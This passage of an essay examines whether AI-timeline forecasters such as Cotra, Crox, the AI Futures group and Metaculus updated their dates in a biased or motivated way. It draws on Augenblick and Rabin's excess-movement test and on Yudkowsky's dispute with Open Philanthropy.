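Ho and colleagues published their estimate of nearly 3x a year in March 2024, ten months before DeepSeek released R1. Neither Cotra nor Davidson seems to have responded with a new version of their model. Crox's rerun in February 2025 appears to be the first to use such a rate, and Alexander's reassessment of Bio Anchors came about a year after that. The delay is longer if measured from the computer-vision study of 2022.

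This looks like slow updating. Crox's rerun appeared a month after DeepSeek's R1, when cheap training was in the news, so publicity may have affected when he did the work. It probably didn't affect the growth rates he used, because he took them from Epoch AI's data, which would have been much the same without DeepSeek.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gives a better test of social motives because it made early dates much easier to defend in public. Cotra had moved her median to 2040 three months earlier. Davidson published his model two months after the release, which might suggest that Open Philanthropy had waited until the result was acceptable. But in the discussion under Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), someone who helped build the model wrote that Davidson had the basic argument in a spreadsheet by December 2021, and that the report was essentially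 final before ChatGPT came out. Another commenter doubted that a large organisation could have noticed the change in mood, changed its strategy and polished a long report in two months.

The AI Futures forecasters reacted fastest, publishing new dates five days after METR's report on Anthropic in November 2026. We would expect forecasters who are learning to revise quickly, but five days is little time to examine an estimate whose best evidence Anthropic had redacted.

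Forecasters can also react too little to strong evidence and too much to weak evidence even when they have no motive to. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found this pattern in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. Someone who ignored Ho and colleagues' study but changed their forecast because of one cheap training run would be making a common mistake.

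### Compensation

A forecaster who wants to keep a particular date can correct one input and then adjust another to cancel the effect. One reader of *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* suspected that social pressure may have more or less settled Cotra's answer in advance, and that if she had used the right rate of algorithmic progress, she would have changed other inputs until the date sounded reasonable again. The reader didn't accuse her of deliberate deception.

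The reader's main evidence was Cotra's 2022 revision. She moved her median ten years earlier without a new measurement of algorithmic progress, so she could evidently have reached an earlier date from the start by choosing other defensible inputs. She also wrote that the changes came mostly from more thinking and conversations, and much less from events in the world. The reader found it suspicious that such changes moved in the same direction as the general mood.

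Alexander replied that he found this less plausible after looking into it. Cotra had only one real study of algorithmic progress, so she had little freedom over that input, and he thought her other inputs were roughly right. She assumed slower progress than the study found, but she said so openly. Even if she had assumed faster progress instead, he argued, her date would still have been far too late.

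This is a good defence of her growth rates, but it doesn't cover the training requirement, where she had much more freedom. With other people's inputs, her model has produced medians from about 2030 to about 2090. So the reader is right that she could have reached a different date, but that isn't evidence that she chose her inputs to get 2050.

Her behaviour in 2022 also counts against the idea that she was protecting her old date. When she found that computation was much cheaper than she had assumed, she could have kept that date by raising the training requirement, but she lowered the requirement instead. She might still have been adjusting her inputs to reach a newly popular date, but anyone arguing this would need to show that 2040 had become popular by August 2022.

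Crox's rerun deserves the same suspicion. His large cut to Davidson's requirement relied on a guess about how much research existing AI could do, and his date of 2030 was also the Metaculus median at about the time he published. Social pressure could have pulled his forecast towards that date in 2025, just as it could have held a forecast at 2050 in 2020.

The evidence here is no more conclusive than in Cotra's case. Adjusting the guess about research would have been a poor way to reach a chosen date, since a more cautious guess delays automation by only a few months. Crox also published a much later scenario and chose the more cautious way of fitting the model to past algorithmic progress. Still, his headline forecast depends on a requirement that nobody can check.

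In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Kokotajlo recalls going through the spreadsheet for Cotra's model, changing each input to what he thought was right, and getting a median of about 2030. A critic asked why he didn't simply admit that the intuition came first, if the same method could yield either 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo thought using the model had changed his intuitions, though he found it hard to be sure, and he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe.

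The best protection against motivated updating would be to fix the inputs before seeing the date the model produces. Hadshar's exercise came close to this, because the superforecasters had made their estimates without seeing what date Cotra's model would produce from them. Choosing inputs blindly prevents anyone from steering towards a date, but it also removes a useful check, since an absurd result can reveal a bad input. The AI Futures forecasters use a reasonable compromise, publishing the model's date and their own adjusted date separately so readers can see how much comes from judgement.

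### Drift

A forecaster who expects new evidence to raise their probability on average should raise it now. They may still be able to predict the direction of their next revision, though people often assume they shouldn't be, as Carlsmith (2023) explains in *Predictable updating about AI risk*. Suppose you are 99% sure that a candidate has won an election and are about to open a newspaper that will report who won. There is a 99% chance that your probability will rise by one point and a 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points, so the expected change is zero.

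By the same principle, a forecaster should give at most a 50% chance that their probability will ever double, and at most a 10% chance that it will ever grow tenfold. Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, so in 2020 she should have given at most a 43% chance (15 ÷ 35) that it would ever reach 35%. The limit is lower, at 18% (9 ÷ 50), for going from the 9% that Bio Anchors roughly implies for April 2030 to the even odds on Metaculus today. Neither change is unlikely enough to suggest bad reasoning.

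Carlsmith applied the rule to himself. In 2021, while working at Open Philanthropy, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%. He had also given a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then, which implied a risk of only about 8% if it did. He soon realised that he would be much more worried than 8% suggested if he were facing such machines, and he more than doubled his estimate. He wasn't sure he had seen enough new evidence to justify this, and thought he might have been wrong before. He thinks embarrassment, status and group loyalty do more to stop people changing their minds than the wish to be consistent.

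Forecasts of dates should also usually drift later. Suppose AGI has a 6.7% chance of arriving each year, so the median arrival date is ten years away. There is a 93% chance that a year passes without AGI, in which case the median is still ten years away and the forecast date has moved a year later. The expected date still doesn't change on average, because this likely delay is offset by the small chance that AGI arrives this year, about 14 years earlier than expected.

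Cotra revised her forecasts towards faster progress three times. In 2022 she moved her median for transformative AI earlier, by January 2025 she had brought forward her date for automating remote work, and in March 2026 she raised her forecast of time horizons. If the revisions had been independent and equally likely to go in either direction, all three would have gone towards faster progress one time in eight. This is weak evidence of a bias, and the revisions weren't independent, because faster progress than she expected in 2020 could account for all of them.

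Other forecasters changed direction. In December 2025 the AI Futures group moved its dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier again. The Metaculus median has also moved in both directions since the start of 2025. A constant desire for early or late dates wouldn't produce these reversals. But the forecasters often changed direction at about the same time, so they may have seen the same evidence or been watching one another.

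### Excess movement

Reversals can be a sign of a different problem, which is changing one's mind a great deal without learning much. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, developed a test for this that works even if the tester has no idea what the right forecast was. It uses two quantities, where p is the probability someone gives to an event:

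movement = the sum of the squared changes in p

uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

Uncertainty is greatest at 50% and falls to zero when the answer is known. Augenblick and Rabin proved that, for someone who updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. This holds because, if p is the current probability and q is the next one, the movement in that step minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − q). Someone who updates correctly expects q to equal p on average, so the expected difference is zero.

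Before two coin tosses, the chance that both land heads is 25%, so uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. If the first coin lands tails, the probability falls to zero, for a movement of 0.25², or 0.0625. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.25² + 0.5², or 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, the same as the initial uncertainty.

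Now suppose a forecaster's probability of AGI by some date goes from 20% to 50%, down to 25% and up to 45%.

| Step | Squared change | Uncertainty afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start at 20% | | 0.16 |
| Rise to 50% | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Fall to 25% | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| Rise to 45% | 0.04 | 0.2475 |

This forecaster has changed their mind three times. The movement is about 0.19, while uncertainty has risen by about 0.09.

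One such sequence doesn't prove that a forecaster updated badly, because the equality holds only on average and good forecasters are sometimes unlucky. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested estimating how unlucky by multiplying the highest probabilities a good forecaster could assign to each step. Here those are 40%, 67% and 56%, so the whole sequence could happen to a good forecaster up to 15% of the time. Augenblick and Rabin also give a formula for a limit on total movement that a good forecaster would exceed at most 5% of the time. For a forecaster who starts at 20%, the limit is about 2.2, and passing it would take about 35 swings of 25 percentage points. They consider such limits very cautious, but this forecaster's movement would fall below even a much lower one.

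The test becomes useful with many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved too much on one question tended to do the same on others. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their main test only when total movement is at least 3, which would take about 16 sequences like the one above. Few AI forecasters have published that many dated probabilities for the same events.

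Most AI forecasters publish a median date instead, which is even less useful for this purpose. Augenblick and Rabin proved that any sequence of expected values could be likely for a good forecaster if nobody knows how uncertain the forecaster was. A five-year swing might be reasonable for someone whose forecast covers a century, but strange for someone sure to within two years. The Metaculus median swung during 2025 while the range of forecasts ended up about as wide as before, so the swings may be excess movement. But a median behaves differently from an expected value, and the group of forecasters also changed.

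Even clear excess movement wouldn't reveal a motive, because it usually comes from overreacting to news or forgetting what one knew before. Too little movement can come from underreacting to news or giving too much weight to an existing belief. Augenblick and Rabin note that a different version of their test would better detect motivated beliefs. It measures whether someone's probabilities keep returning to a particular value, but the tester has to know beforehand which value the person favours.

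### Who gains from which date?

It is rarely obvious which date someone would favour. AI companies can use early dates to attract investors and staff, but early dates also give governments a reason to regulate those companies. Investors in AI companies gain if others come to expect rapid progress. One commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* said that some of Open Philanthropy's advisers had earned unusually high returns by betting on faster progress than the market expected. Those bets gave the advisers an interest in early dates, but the fact that they risked their own money also suggests that they sincerely expected rapid progress.

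Early dates make the work of AI safety organisations seem more urgent, but a missed date damages their credibility. Yudkowsky criticised the title of *AI 2027* for this reason. Concern about safety can also lead people to keep early dates to themselves. Another commenter recalled that about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy gave a private talk in 2018. They wanted to take early dates seriously but demanded confidentiality, because they feared others would conclude AI was important without seeing that it was dangerous.

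Sceptics have interests too. Matthew Barnett, who wrote the Metaculus question on general AI, expects transformative AI in about 2045. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu defend their company, Mechanize, against critics who say its work will destroy the world. A later date for transformative AI makes that danger seem less pressing. But Besiroglu also worked on Ho and colleagues' 2024 study, which is evidence for earlier dates.

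An interest is therefore a reason to check someone's inputs more carefully, but it can't prove why they chose them. One of Alexander's readers had often tried to discount forecasts by guessing at the forecasters' motives, and found that this was easy to justify but misleading.

### Yudkowsky's charge against Open Philanthropy

In December 2025, Yudkowsky made the most detailed public accusation of motivated forecasting. He wrote that Open Philanthropy and much of the effective altruism movement had reached poor forecasts by invalid reasoning. He also said that these forecasts controlled funding and that Open Philanthropy had promoted them over saner ones. His main example was Cotra's 30-year median. He accepted that the staff were earnest but called their conclusions "ultimately self-serving", because he thought they hadn't realised how hard it is to avoid believing what pleases one's funders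 and friends.

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he suspected that Open Philanthropy had somehow arrived at the opinions that would earn it the best balance of approving and contemptuous looks from the people it cared about. He would count only views from before ChatGPT as evidence against this, since predicting early dates did little harm to a forecaster's status afterwards. He also set aside the organisation's tolerance of dissent. He wanted to know whether people with earlier dates had controlled substantial funding, or whether Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views.

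Some replies disputed the account of what people had believed. In 2017, Ord had asked eight researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute when they expected AGI, and he reported their median dates as 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle of these is 2034, far earlier than Cotra's date. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill said that his own forecast at the time had been wrong, but he remembered that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra did. These replies are better evidence against the charge about Oxford than against the one about Open Philanthropy.

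A former researcher at a centre funded by Open Philanthropy agreed that the organisation's view in 2020 amounted to a median forecast of about 30 years. But when the researcher once asked a staff member for an opinion, the staff member declined to give one, because Open Philanthropy didn't want researchers to adapt their views to its own. Someone else estimated that most of its AI safety spending was aimed at scenarios with earlier dates or greater danger than its supposed official view. Many staff thought work on those scenarios could achieve more. If that is right, Cotra's median influenced the spending much less than Yudkowsky believed, though the estimate is one person's impression.

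Another commenter pointed out that superforecasters had been even further off, particularly about spending on training runs. If people outside Open Philanthropy made the same kind of mistake on a larger scale, the mistake can be explained without pressure from Open Philanthropy's own friends and funders. A wider social pressure could still have affected everyone.

Yudkowsky replied that organisations can signal which kinds of disagreement they would welcome. He cited Open Philanthropy's contest for essays that might change its mind, saying that all the prize money went to arguments for later dates and lower risk. A commenter on *Announcing the winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* also thought the winning essays favoured less worry. But the awards came after ChatGPT, so by Yudkowsky's own rule they provide little evidence about the earlier period. Open Philanthropy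 also may not have had one view to protect. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, lukeprog wrote that no single institutional view existed, in response to a related charge about what its staff could say "in polite company".

It is also too early to say that Cotra's date was worse than Yudkowsky's. In 2017 Yudkowsky made an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. Just after ChatGPT came out, he wrote that children conceived then might have "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten, which one commenter read as a median date of about late 2028. Yudkowsky replied that his real position had been that nobody knew, and that he had called Cotra's date too late only because people pressed him to say whether it was too early or too late.

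The evidence supports Yudkowsky's description of Open Philanthropy's median better than his explanation of it. The account of the 2018 talk comes closest to evidence of a motive, because it suggests that some people near the organisation kept their real forecasts private for strategic reasons. But the account is one person's memory of a confidential event, and hiding an early forecast is different from persuading oneself of a late one. To avoid such disputes in future, a commenter suggested that forecasters who can't publish a belief could publish its hash, a short code calculated from the text, and release the text years later so that anyone could confirm what they had believed at the time.
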